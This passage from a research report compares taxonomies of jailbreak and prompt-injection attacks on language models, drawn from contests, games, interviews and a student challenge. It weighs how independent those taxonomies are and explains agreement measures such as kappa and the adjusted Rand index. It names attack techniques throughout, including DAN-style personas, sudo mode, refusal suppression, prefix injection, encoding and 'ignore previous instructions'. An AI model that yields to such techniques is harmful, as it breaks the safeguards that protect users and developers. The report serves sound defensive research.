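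Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, also collected attacks through a game, Gandalf, in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. Their dataset has 279,675 prompts that 15,448 users wrote in October and November 2024. They distinguish an attack's payload (what the attacker wants the model to do) from its trigger (the technique for getting the model to do it). The payload in Gandalf is nearly always revealing the password, so they classified the prompts by trigger.

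The researchers followed the HackAPrompt list rather than deriving new categories. They used active learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people and selects the examples it most needs labelled next. The results can show how common certain known techniques were in a second game, but a technique missing from the earlier list had little chance of becoming a category.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic contest, in which participants emailed a simulated user whose AI assistant could read and send mail. They succeeded if the assistant retrieved their email, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant sent a message the user had not asked for. Across two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 unique prompts.

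A language model labelled the attacks as direct instruction, obfuscation or social engineering (in this contest, instructions disguised as ordinary correspondence). The researchers checked 200 of the labels and judged 198 correct. This check is a weaker test than having a person label the same prompts without seeing the model's labels, because a reviewer may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen.

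The current version of the paper also has a more detailed list of 12 families. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the successful attacks from the second phase in batches of ten, and the model revised a list of techniques after each batch. Four families involve faking something: an authority, a summary, a policy or runtime message, or the format of a tool call. The other eight are social pressure, obfuscation, task laundering, contextual lookup, attacks on parsers and boundaries, sparse structured content, packaging as a meta-prompt, and simulation or anti-forensics. The procedure resembles constant comparison in grounded theory, except that a model did the comparing. The model's training data presumably included published lists of attacks, and it is hard to tell how much they shaped its list.

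The choice of material also matters here. In the second phase, the organizers blocked paraphrases of first-phase attacks and removed the special tokens that many leading teams had relied on. The 12 families therefore describe the attacks that still worked after the most familiar ones were filtered out.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried two clustering algorithms, which group prompts with similar wording. One sorted the prompts into 500 clusters, a number the user chooses in advance. The other found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts ungrouped. The number of categories in a machine-made list can therefore depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings.

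### Red teamers who label their own attacks

Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used a list that came out of everyday work. Scale AI, where most of them worked, tests models for other companies, and its red teamers had built up seven tactics over dozens of commercial projects. (Riley Goodside, whom Inie and colleagues had interviewed, is one of the authors.)

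| Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the harmful content openly |
| Echoing | Has the model repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement |
| Hidden intention streamline | Makes a series of requests that seem harmless separately but add up to a harmful one |
| Injection | Supplies a specific input to get a particular result in the answer |
| Obfuscation | Buries harmful content among harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data |
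| Output format | Demands an answer in a particular style or format |
| Request framing | Adds a context, such as a story or an emergency, that makes the model more likely to comply |

The researchers then had experienced red teamers attack several defended models through a chat window. For most of the tests, each person had up to 30 minutes per harmful request. The published dataset has 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts. About nine in ten of the successes took more than one turn. The hidden intention tactic cannot work in a single turn, so a study of single prompts, such as HackAPrompt's, would have missed it.

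After each successful attack, the red teamer chose the tactic they considered dominant, even if the attack combined several. Like the interviews, this method draws on what attackers know about their own aims, but two people may disagree about which tactic is dominant. Reviewers and GPT-4o checked whether each response was harmful but did not check the choice of tactic, and the main text gives no agreement figure.

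The origin of the seven tactics is also hard to judge. Li and colleagues write that the framework developed "organically and continuously", but they do not describe which attacks led to a new tactic or how they settled doubtful cases. The commercial projects probably covered far more attacks than any of the academic studies, but outsiders cannot repeat the sorting.

### The challenge at Sapienza University

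Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, combined attacks from a new exercise with categories from earlier papers. In the exercise, 48 students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They worked in groups on nine tasks in three areas.

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
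| Attacks on data | Bring out gender bias; bring out ethnic bias; obtain private information |
| Attacks on the model | Obtain information that could cause physical harm; obtain information that could cause other harm; make the model state falsehoods |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Break an arbitrary rule in the system prompt; reveal a hidden word; extract parts of the system prompt |

The infrastructure tasks involve overriding the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to a model. Damianakis and Psounis would therefore class these tasks as prompt injections, but Giarrusso and colleagues use "jailbreak" for all nine tasks. The range of tasks gave the students reasons to try techniques that a contest with one target phrase would not reward.

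The challenge produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking prompts in each. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand and allowed several labels for each. They do not report how many labellers there were or how often the labellers agreed.

Their taxonomy has three levels. Each of the seven families at the top is supposed to represent one mechanism by which a prompt gets past a model's safeguards.

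| Family | What the attacker does | Techniques | Earlier categories cited for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or puts the request in a fictional or harmless-looking setting | Role play; benign context framing; fictional framing | Cognitive hacking; pretending; virtualization |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is running with special permissions or no restrictions | Sudo/admin mode; jailbroken model simulation; typographical authority simulation | Privilege escalation |
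| Persuasion | Uses arguments or pressure that might work on a person | Logic and evidence; authority and norms; emotion, reciprocity and commitment; instruction repetition; urgency and scarcity; manipulation and coercion | Forty persuasion techniques in thirteen strategies |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | Makes the context so complex or distracting that safety rules have less effect | Distractor instructions; mathematical and decomposition attacks; indirect task deflection; context saturation | Attention shifting |
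| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording of the request | Surface obfuscation; token splitting; semantic rewriting; linguistic encoding; lexical techniques; embedded prompting | Mismatched generalization; orthographic techniques; obfuscation; character-level encoding |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model aims that clash with its safety training | Prefix injection; instruction masking; refusal suppression; context ignoring; assumption of responsibility; objective juxtaposition | Competing objectives; goal hijacking |
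| Data poisoning | Plants false or harmful material in the conversation, often little by little | Incremental poisoning; many-shot jailbreaking; false fact or bias instillation | |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with the data used to train a model, but here it refers only to the text of the conversation. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

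The last column shows that six of the seven families correspond to categories in earlier papers. Even the data poisoning family includes a technique from earlier work, many-shot jailbreaking. Giarrusso and colleagues present their contribution as bringing existing techniques together under consistent names, and they used the challenge to refine the definitions.

The researchers do not identify any category as a discovery from the challenge. In the appendix to the extended version of the paper, a superscript C beside some entries means that they adapted the example prompt from a student's attack, not that the category came from the challenge. One of the marked examples illustrates context ignoring, which was on HackAPrompt's list in 2023.

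A few techniques are defined without reference to earlier work, including typographical authority simulation (using capital letters and similar cues to make a request look like a command) and objective juxtaposition (pairing a legitimate aim with a harmful one). These might have come from the students, but a missing reference is poor evidence of that. Refusal suppression has no reference either, though HackAPrompt's list includes it, and the interview study had already recorded capitalizing.

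Some of the references the paper does give are wrong. It traces cognitive overload to an "attention shifting" category in Yu and colleagues' list. That list has no such category; attention shifting is one of the three types in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy. The paper also credits Liu and colleagues with "character-level encoding", which is not among their ten patterns. Both mistakes are still in the conference text, so tracing a category to its origin requires checking the original papers.

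The first version of the paper, from October 2025, counted 50 strategies. When Giarrusso and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026, they kept the seven families but gave no total. The published text defines 31 techniques within the families, and several have variants. Role play, for example, includes both defined personas and imitations of another AI. Counting all the variants named in the extended version brings the total close to 50, so the researchers may have changed the list's presentation more than its contents. The proceedings version also omits the appendices, which contain the example prompts, success rates by task and a survey of attacks generated by software.

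The students used all seven families. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 conversations, goal conflict in 624, and the rarest family, privilege escalation, in 100. The average conversation had nearly two labels. This shows that each family describes something people do, at least against a small model. It is weaker support for dividing attacks into these seven families, because the annotators applied families taken largely from the literature and would have had to fit most of what they saw into them.

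Outside the seven families, the annotators used "no technique" for 110 conversations in which a student simply made the request, and "automatic attacks" for 51 that relied on trigger text generated by software in earlier research. Automatic attacks had the highest success rate (23.5%) and plain requests the lowest (6.4%). Success rates for the seven families ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning.

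The closest thing to a check on the labels is an experiment in which GPT-5 was given 91 conversations containing a successful jailbreak, without the model's final answer, and asked which techniques the attacker had used. With the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 found on average 26% of the families that the human annotators had marked, compared with 22% without it. The taxonomy helped more with the simpler task of deciding whether a user was attempting a jailbreak at all, raising the detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. The low figure for techniques may be due to GPT-5, but it could also mean that the definitions leave too much room for interpretation. A second human annotator could have helped settle this.

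### Lists that start from theory

Liu and colleagues recognized that a list built from collected prompts can only include attacks that somebody has already posted. They called for a top-down taxonomy and suggested adapting the categories that security researchers use for malicious software.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), by Abhinav Rao and colleagues, groups techniques by level of language, from spelling and word choice up to meaning and context. Orthographic techniques, for example, change how words are written, while cognitive hacking sets up a situation in which the model is more likely to comply. Because the levels come from linguistics and not from the attacks themselves, a level stays in the scheme even if a particular collection has no attacks at it. A list built by coding collected attacks has no such empty categories, so it cannot suggest attacks that nobody has tried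 yet.

Rao and colleagues also keep the technique separate from the attacker's intent and who the attacker is. Several attacks they list aim to make a model leak its prompt but use different techniques, including cognitive hacking and a plain instruction to ignore earlier text. By contrast, some strategies in the topic model's list from Tensor Trust are defined partly by their goal, such as asking for a poem that contains the password.

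Researchers can also group attacks by theories of why safety training fails. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations. In the first, which they called competing objectives, a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. In the second, mismatched generalization, the model can understand an unusual input, such as an encoded one, but its safety training included nothing similar. Damianakis and Psounis note that Wei and colleagues built most of the 30 jailbreak methods they tested from these two ideas. In a coding study, by contrast, researchers start with the attacks and explain them later, if at all.

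Studies sometimes combine the two approaches. The Sapienza taxonomy draws families from both of Wei and colleagues' failures, and its persuasion family condenses a list of forty techniques that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. Annotators then applied these families to real conversations.

### Methods and category counts

The table below covers the lists that researchers built from attack data or applied to it, including the two from the previous section. A dash means the paper's main text gives no agreement figure.

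| Study | Material | How the researchers sorted it | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28 interviews | Grounded theory, with one coder for most interviews | 5 categories, 12 strategies, 35 techniques | – |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | More than 600,000 contest prompts | Merged techniques from earlier papers and added new ones from the contest | 29 techniques | About 75% between GPT-4 and the researchers |
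| Liu and colleagues | 78 online prompts | Three researchers, starting from eight existing patterns | 3 types, 10 patterns | – |
| Yu and colleagues, collected prompts | 448 online prompts | Three researchers wrote the codebook and two coders applied it | 5 categories, 10 patterns | Kappa of 0.873 |
| Yu and colleagues, user study | Attempts by 92 users | Researchers coded separately, then agreed on a codebook | 3 themes, 8 codes | – |
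| Toyer and colleagues | 3,912 successful attacks from a game | Topic model, then merging by hand | 16 strategies | – |
| Pfister and colleagues | 279,675 prompts from a game | Active learning | Trigger types based on HackAPrompt's list | – |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, broad labels | 208,095 unique contest prompts | A language model labelled the attacks | 3 labels | Researchers accepted 198 of 200 |
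| Abdelnabi and colleagues, detailed list | Successful attacks from the second phase | GPT-5.4, in batches of ten | 12 families | – |
| Li and colleagues | 537 conversations by professional red teamers | Attackers labelled their own work with tactics from commercial projects | 7 tactics | – |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 1,364 conversations by 48 students | Labelled by hand with families drawn mostly from earlier papers | 7 families, 31 techniques (50 strategies in the first version) | – |

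## How far the studies were independent

Most of the strategy lists described so far include role play under one name or another. This repetition is good evidence that role play is a real kind of attack if each team arrived at it independently, but if the teams took it from one another, the repetition may only show that they read the same papers.

Two studies can be independent in four respects. Their data are independent if they sorted different attacks. Their attackers are independent if the people who wrote the attacks did not copy each other or a common source. Their coders are independent if different people sorted the attacks without conferring. Their prior categories are independent if neither team started from the other's list, or from a third list that both had read.

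A study can be independent in some ways but not in others. Suppose two teams download prompts from two different websites, but users of both sites have been posting versions of the same DAN prompt. The teams have separate files and coders, but both files partly reflect that prompt's popularity. Or suppose a team recruits people who have never seen a jailbreak, then labels their attempts using a published list of categories. The team has new attackers and new data but takes its categories from earlier work.

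### Data

The interviews, the contests and games, and the challenge at Sapienza University each produced new material. The two studies of online prompts were less independent. Liu and colleagues took all 78 of their prompts from Jailbreak Chat, and Yu and colleagues used the same site as one of their main sources, so the two collections probably have many prompts in common. The HackAPrompt organizers also drew on Jailbreak Chat when they wrote the template for their eighth challenge. Entrants in that challenge could read descriptions of well-known jailbreaks before writing their own attack.

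Shared data can make it easier to compare how two teams sort prompts. Role play dominates the list by Liu and colleagues, while virtual AI simulation is the largest category for Yu and colleagues. The prompts were similar, so much of this difference probably comes from the definitions and the later study's rule of one label per prompt.

### Attackers

Studies that use different data can still draw on attackers who learned from each other. People interviewed by Inie and colleagues described a small circle that traded prompts online. One interviewee said that most of the examples in their blog post were other people's work, which they had only collected and analyzed. Professional red teamers from different companies also shared an invitation-only Slack workspace.

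Inie and colleagues thank 26 of their 28 participants by name, and some of these people wrote papers that later teams used. Ian Ribeiro co-wrote, with Fábio Perez, the 2022 paper that introduced "goal hijacking". Kai Greshake was the lead author of a 2023 paper on injections hidden in web pages and other outside material. Schulhoff and colleagues drew on both papers for the HackAPrompt list. Riley Goodside, another participant, co-wrote the study that used Scale AI's seven tactics.

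A fourth participant, Hyrum Anderson, co-wrote a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Inie and colleagues cite it among the later taxonomies that they say "only confirm and support" their findings. But the NIST taxonomy is weak confirmation of what the interviewees said, because one of them co-wrote it. It also sorts attacks by other properties, such as the stage of a model's training at which they happen and how much the attacker knows.

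The circle did not include everyone who was inventing jailbreaks. In early 2023, Schulhoff described eight patterns in *Jailbreaking*, a page of the online guide Learn Prompting. He illustrated six with 2022 posts by named Twitter users, and none of the six users is among the participants Inie and colleagues name. But both groups were using Twitter in the same few weeks or months, so they may well have seen each other's posts.

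Later attackers had more published material to copy. The HackAPrompt organizers held office hours on Learn Prompting's Discord server, which had more than 20,000 members, so many entrants had probably read Learn Prompting's guide. The students at Sapienza used DAN prompts in 22 conversations. The study by Yu and colleagues offers better evidence of separate invention, because its novices arrived at familiar strategies without examples from the researchers.

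### Coders

The people who sorted the attacks overlap less. The papers by Inie, Liu, Yu, Schulhoff, Giarrusso and their colleagues have no author in common. The clearest connection is Schulhoff, who wrote the web page that Liu and colleagues started from and later led the HackAPrompt paper.

In two of the studies, though, some of the attackers were also researchers. The interviewee who joined the interview team as a coder appears to be Jonathan Stray, whom the paper lists as both an author and a participant. The other two researchers had already coded his interview when he joined. Four of the HackAPrompt paper's ten authors were winners of the contest. The paper does not specify whether they helped classify the prompts.

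Attackers make valuable coders because they can explain what a prompt was meant to do. But a coder from the same circle as the interviewees may find their way of dividing up attacks natural, where an outsider would question it.

### Prior categories

Researchers borrowed categories more freely than anything else. HackAPrompt's list of categories began as a literature review. When Schulhoff and colleagues removed duplicates, they merged "payload splitting" and "token smuggling", for example, because the definitions were similar. Two earlier teams had used "direct instruction attack" and "direct injection attack" for different things, so Schulhoff and colleagues replaced both terms with names that are harder to confuse.

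Their credits show how much of the list came from the review:

- They credit Rao and colleagues with six techniques, including cognitive hacking, task deflection and instruction repetition.
- Five come from Wei and colleagues, including refusal suppression and style injection.
- Obfuscation, payload splitting and virtualization come from a 2023 paper by Daniel Kang and colleagues, who adapted standard computer security attacks to language models.
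- Typos come from Greshake's paper, and context ignoring from a paper on prompt injection by Yi Liu, who also led the study of 78 jailbreak prompts.

The contest itself contributed less to the list. Context overflow was new, but Schulhoff and colleagues credit the defined dictionary attack to an associate who found it just before the contest, and the special case attack to Aayush Gupta, who had tested the challenges before launch. "Cognitive hacking", the entry closest to role play, came from Rao and colleagues rather than from the 600,000 prompts, although the prompts could still show how often people used it.

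Liu and colleagues also began with existing categories, the eight patterns on Schulhoff's web page. Seven of their ten final patterns have the same names as patterns on that page, including the two most common, character role play and assumed responsibility. The three they added were text continuation, program execution and translation. Schulhoff and colleagues in turn used the paper by Liu and colleagues as a source for HackAPrompt.

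Yu and colleagues formed their categories while reading the prompts. Yet the three patterns in their "structured response" category are text continuation, program execution and language translation. They mention other recent attempts to find patterns in jailbreak prompts, so they may have had an earlier list in mind. Or both teams may have seen the same prompts on Jailbreak Chat. In either case, the two teams did not arrive at the matching patterns independently.

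Giarrusso and colleagues say they consolidated earlier lists, and their cross-references show some of what they borrowed. Their list and HackAPrompt's both include instruction repetition, which both teams credit to Rao and colleagues, and distractor instructions, which both credit to Wei and colleagues. A reader who counted lists would find each technique twice, although each has one source.

In 2022 a Twitter user proposed a "kernel mode" for ChatGPT, and Schulhoff's page gave it as an example of "sudo mode". Liu and colleagues kept sudo mode as a pattern and placed it under privilege escalation. Giarrusso and colleagues then made privilege escalation one of their seven families, noted that it corresponds to Liu and colleagues' type, and listed "sudo/admin mode" first among its techniques.

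The most complete borrowing is by 0din, which runs a bug bounty for AI models. According to 0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, the company based its scheme on the interview study, including the division into categories, strategies and techniques. The five headings in 0din's *Categories* are the same as those of Inie and colleagues, and the introduction to them still refers to "participants in the study". A researcher who later finds that most of the bounty's reports fit these headings will not have discovered the five categories independently.

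The interview study is the most likely to have come first. Its interviews ended in January 2023, and the lists by Liu, Rao and their colleagues appeared in May, the month HackAPrompt opened, so the interviewees could not have learned their methods from those lists. This is stronger evidence of independence for the techniques than for the strategies and categories, which the researchers named during the analysis. Inie and colleagues kept notes on their early findings while they were interviewing, but they first posted the paper in November 2023, when other lists were already available. The term "goal hijacking" was in print even before the interviews began.

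Rao and colleagues took their categories from linguistics, and Zeng and colleagues took theirs from the social sciences, so both lists came from outside the jailbreaking community. Inie and colleagues note that both lists overlap with theirs. The overlap on persuasion is more impressive than most, because Inie's team found the category by listening to attackers and Zeng's team found it by reading research on how people influence each other.

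### Documented links

The table lists the main links between the studies. It includes only links that the papers or web pages document, so it leaves out possible influences, such as one that might explain the three patterns Liu and Yu share.

| Earlier source | Later study | Link | Independence reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Chat | Liu and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Both teams collected prompts there | Data |
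| Schulhoff's web page | Liu and colleagues | Eight starting patterns | Prior categories |
| Liu and colleagues | Schulhoff and colleagues | Part of the literature review | Prior categories |
| Papers led by Rao, Wei, Kang and Greshake | Schulhoff and colleagues | Many of the 29 techniques | Prior categories |
| Inie and colleagues | Schulhoff and colleagues | Greshake and Ribeiro gave interviews and wrote papers used for the later list | Attackers |
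| Inie and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Goodside gave an interview and co-wrote the later paper | Attackers |
| Inie and colleagues | NIST taxonomy | Anderson gave an interview and co-wrote the later taxonomy | Attackers |
| Published DAN prompts | Giarrusso and colleagues | Students reused them in 22 conversations | Attackers |
| Lists by Liu, Yu, Rao, Wei, Schulhoff and others | Giarrusso and colleagues | Families and techniques | Prior categories |
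| Schulhoff and colleagues | Pfister and colleagues | Types of trigger | Prior categories |
| Inie and colleagues | 0din | The whole scheme | Prior categories |

The links between studies differ in strength. 0din adopted an entire scheme, whereas Goodside's interview and later work at Scale AI show only that he could have carried ideas between the two studies.

### What copying does to the evidence

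A calculation with invented numbers shows how much copying can matter. A category is robust here if other teams would tend to find the same kind of attack in other data. Suppose a robust category has a 0.8 probability of appearing in any given study, while one that is not robust, perhaps because it reflects a passing fashion, has a 0.3 probability. Before looking at any studies, a reader gives the category a 0.5 probability of being robust.

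Three independent studies then all include the category. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is robust becomes

(0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.256 / 0.2695 ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that two of the three teams simply copied the category from the first. They would have included it whether or not it was robust, so their lists add no information. Only one recurrence counts:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

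Three lists can share a category whether the teams worked independently or there was copying. The chance that the shared category is not robust is about one in twenty if the teams worked independently and more than one in four if there was copying. These figures use illustrative inputs, not data from the studies, but copying weakens the evidence whenever a robust category is more likely to recur than one that is not.

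Studies that share data or attackers can arrive at the same categories even if nobody copies one. If three teams sort prompts from the same forum while the DAN jailbreak is popular there, all three will probably end up with a category that fits DAN. Because their results all depend on what was popular on that forum, they don't count as three independent observations.

If a fourth independent team looks for patterns and does not find the category, the probability that the category is robust falls from 0.95 to about 0.84, because a team would miss a robust category 20% of the time and any other category 70% of the time. This assumes that the fourth team had a fair chance of finding it. The HackAPrompt team did not have a fair chance of finding persuasion, because its target phrase was harmless.

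### When a borrowed category still gets a test

A team that borrows a category can reply that it did more than copy, because it also applied the category to new attacks. This is a good reply if the team would have dropped the category when the new attacks did not support it. Suppose that the two borrowing teams in the example always keep a robust category, but drop half of those that are not robust. The probability after three lists is then

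(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.4375 ≈ 0.91.

On these numbers, a study that borrows categories but has a real chance of rejecting them is therefore almost as informative as one that starts from nothing. If the teams never drop a borrowed category, the figure goes back to 0.73.

Liu and colleagues partly meet this condition. They revised their starting list after a first round of sorting, and their final list no longer has "simple pretending", from Schulhoff's page, as a separate pattern. But they required little evidence to keep a pattern, and kept translation on the basis of one prompt.

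HackAPrompt's list is a poor test of the techniques it took from earlier papers. The contest could not have shown that virtualization or indirect prompt injection should be removed, because virtualization needs several prompts and every prompt in the contest was direct. Their presence on the list is therefore not evidence that they belong there. There is better evidence for the techniques that GPT-4 identified in the sample of 1,000 prompts, though it depends on how accurately GPT-4 labelled them.

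Giarrusso and colleagues applied their families to new conversations with a model that none of the earlier teams had attacked, and found all seven. The annotators could mark a conversation as having no technique, so they did not have to force a plain request into a family. However, the researchers do not report dropping any borrowed family or technique for lack of examples, and it is unclear how rare one would have had to be before they dropped it.

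The attackers also need to be new for such a test to work well. Role play appeared 331 times in the Sapienza conversations as part of a combined attack, and in 240 of these the student asked the model to act as another AI. DAN, a famous prompt, works the same way, and the students had access to published versions of it. They may have invented some of these 240 requests themselves and taken others from DAN. To tell which, the researchers would need to know what each student had read before the session.

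## How two taxonomies are matched and their agreement measured

To count how often a category recurs, researchers first have to decide when entries in two lists are the same category. For example, HackAPrompt's list has no entry called role play, but its "cognitive hacking" gives the model a role that makes it easier to control. Whether this counts as role play depends on how closely the definitions have to agree. Researchers can record such decisions in a crosswalk, a table that pairs each category of one taxonomy with its counterparts in another.

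People who work with security standards have a similar problem, since standards divide the same subject differently. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, criticize many existing mappings for recording only that two items are related. A mapping might link "identity governance" in one standard to "account management" in another without specifying whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is part of the other. Readers then have to study both documents to find out.

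### The matching procedure

Scarfone and colleagues advise writing down the purpose of a mapping, and any assumptions, before starting. The purpose affects how close a match has to be. A company transferring old test results to a new list of attacks can use broad matches, because it only needs a sensible place for each old category. Someone who wants to know whether two teams discovered the same thing needs closer matches.

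The next step is to bring both lists to the same level of detail. Inie and colleagues list Base64 and ROT13 as separate techniques, while Schulhoff and colleagues give both as examples of one technique, syntactic transformation. Both teams recognize the same attacks, so it makes sense to merge the two interview entries before comparing them with the contest entry. Merging should stop once the entries have the same scope, because broader entries are easier to match.

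The comparison should rely on definitions and examples, since names can mislead. "Stylizing" in the interview list and "style injection" in HackAPrompt's sound alike, but stylizing changes the wording of the prompt, while style injection dictates the style of the answer, for example by forbidding long words because the model's usual refusals contain them. "Transformer translatable tokens" and "anomalous token" sound different but describe the same trick. A useful test is to take examples from each list and look for their place in the other.

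Two entries overlap only if the same feature of a prompt fits both definitions. It is not enough that one prompt can use both. For example, an attacker can write a request in Base64 and also give the model a persona, but encoding and personas are different techniques.

The crosswalk should also record how each pair is related. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* gives five options: equal to, subset of, superset of, intersects with, and not related to. An entry is absent from the other list if it is unrelated to everything there. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, which applies the same scheme to security and privacy requirements, also lets people record the strength of each match. This is useful because overlaps can range from nearly complete to very slight.

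A second person should then repeat the matching without seeing the first person's decisions. Scarfone and colleagues warn that specialists may rely on their own undocumented understanding of a concept when they map it, and a second attempt can expose this. The finished crosswalk should list the unmatched entries on both sides with a likely reason for each, such as that the other team overlooked the category or that its material could not have contained it.

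### Coverage and Jaccard overlap

The simplest measure is coverage, the proportion of one list's entries that have a counterpart in the other:

coverage of A by B = entries in A with a counterpart in B / all entries in A.

Researchers have to calculate coverage in each direction. If each entry in a 10-entry list matches a different entry in a 40-entry list, the long list covers 100% of the short one, but the short list covers only 25% of the long one. Reporting only the first figure would make the lists look interchangeable.

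Jaccard overlap combines both directions by dividing the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries in the two lists together. If the lists have *a* and *b* entries and share *m*, then

*J* = *m* / (*a* + *b* − *m*).

For the lists of 10 and 40, this is 10 / (10 + 40 − 10) = 0.25. The formula assumes that each entry has at most one counterpart. If three entries in one list overlap with one entry in the other, *m* has no obvious value.

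Both measures need only the two lists and a decision about which entries match. They show whether the lists cover the same kinds of attacks, but not whether two teams would sort a set of real attacks the same way.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the labels that two people, or two teams, give to the same items. It requires them to choose from the same headings. If *p*ₒ is the proportion of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

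κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The two hypothetical teams in the introduction sorted six attacks under "role play" and "persuasion". Team A put the first four under role play and the last two under persuasion, while Team B put the first two under role play and the rest under persuasion. They gave the same label to four of the six attacks, so *p*ₒ is 0.67. Team A used the role play label for 4/6 of the attacks and Team B for 2/6, and these proportions are reversed for persuasion. The chance agreement is therefore (4/6 × 2/6) + (2/6 × 4/6) = 0.44, and kappa is (0.67 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.40.

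Kappa is also a good way to check a crosswalk. Suppose two people compare a list of 32 entries with a list of 29, which makes 928 possible pairs. Each person marks 30 pairs as matches, and 20 of these are the same. They agree on 908 of the 928 pairs, or 98%, but kappa is only about 0.66 because they agree mostly on unrelated pairs, which make up almost all of the total.

### The adjusted Rand index

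The adjusted Rand index (ARI) also requires both teams to sort the same attacks, but they can use different headings and different numbers of groups. It considers every possible pair of attacks and asks whether each team put the two together. The formula is

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*),

where *S* is the number of pairs that both teams put together, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the average of the two teams' totals. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, and random ones have an ARI of about 0.

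Suppose one team sorts six attacks into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another sorts them into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Six attacks make 15 pairs. The first team puts the two attacks in the same group for six of these pairs, and the second team does so for three. Both teams group 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, so *S*, the number of pairs grouped together by both teams, is 2.

If the second team had filled its groups at random, each of its three pairs would have had a 6 in 15 chance of also being together in the first team's grouping. This gives *E* = 3 × 6/15 = 1.2. The average of the two totals is *M* = (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5. Therefore

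ARI = (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2) = 0.8 / 3.3 ≈ 0.24.

Both teams also keep eight pairs apart, so they agree on ten of the 15 pairs, or 67%. The ARI is much lower because it corrects for chance agreement, and teams that use small groups keep most pairs apart however they sort.

The ARI also falls when one team uses finer categories than the other. Suppose the second team had instead used {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. This grouping is compatible with the first team's and only separates attack 6 from 4 and 5, but the ARI would be (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6) ≈ 0.71, well short of 1. A low ARI can therefore reflect a difference in detail, which is another reason to settle the level of detail first.

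For the role play and persuasion teams, ARI and kappa give quite different results. Each team grouped seven pairs of attacks together, and three of those pairs were the same for both teams, when chance would produce 49/15 ≈ 3.27. The ARI is therefore (3 − 3.27) / (7 − 3.27) ≈ −0.07, slightly worse than chance, although kappa was 0.40. Kappa is higher because it counts the four attacks that both teams gave the same name, while ARI depends only on which attacks are grouped together.

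| Measure | What it compares | Do both teams have to label the same attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Entries in one list that have a counterpart in the other | No |
| Jaccard overlap | Shared entries as a proportion of all distinct entries | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels chosen from the same headings | Yes |
| ARI | Which attacks each team puts together | Yes, but the headings can differ |

ARI assumes that each attack belongs to only one group, so it doesn't directly fit schemes that give an attack several labels. Damianakis and Psounis therefore treated each distinct combination of labels as a separate category. To test whether software that groups similar texts would reproduce their taxonomy, they compared its groups with their labels for 4,663 attack templates. The labels formed 631 combinations, with an average of about seven templates in each. This method makes ARI usable, but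 it treats two attacks that share three labels out of four as completely different.

In Damianakis and Psounis's best result, 33 groups made by software had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.387. Normalized mutual information, another common measure, was higher for the same groups, at 0.609, partly because it does not correct for chance. Damianakis and Psounis caution that there is no universal threshold for a good score, since the values depend on the number and sizes of the groups. ARIs from different comparisons of taxonomies may therefore not be comparable.

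### A crosswalk between the interview and contest lists

Neither Inie and colleagues nor Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the other team's material, so kappa and ARI cannot be computed. Coverage and Jaccard overlap need only a crosswalk between the two sets of categories. The crosswalk below was made for this report, and no second person has repeated it.

The interview list has 34 distinct techniques. Merging Base64 with ROT13, and DAN with other personas, brings the number down to 32.

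HackAPrompt's 29 techniques are harder to identify. Schulhoff and colleagues give that total in their conclusion, but their text defines 30 possible techniques, even after excluding four entries about the form of instructions, their delivery or the reasons attacks work. The crosswalk reaches 29 by leaving out variables, which the paper describes only as an ingredient of payload splitting. The paper's diagram shows a slightly different set. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it includes code injection, which the text never defines, and omits prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase that makes a refusal unlikely.

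In the table, "narrower" means that HackAPrompt's entry covers less than the interview entry, and "broader" means that it covers more.

| HackAPrompt technique | Closest interview entry | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context ignoring | Ignore previous instructions | Equal | Both tell the model to disregard what came before |
| Few shot | Give examples | Equal | Both supply examples for the model to continue |
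| Syntactic transformation | Base64 and ROT13 | Equal | Both encode the words |
| Cognitive hacking | DAN and personas | Equal | Both give the model a role |
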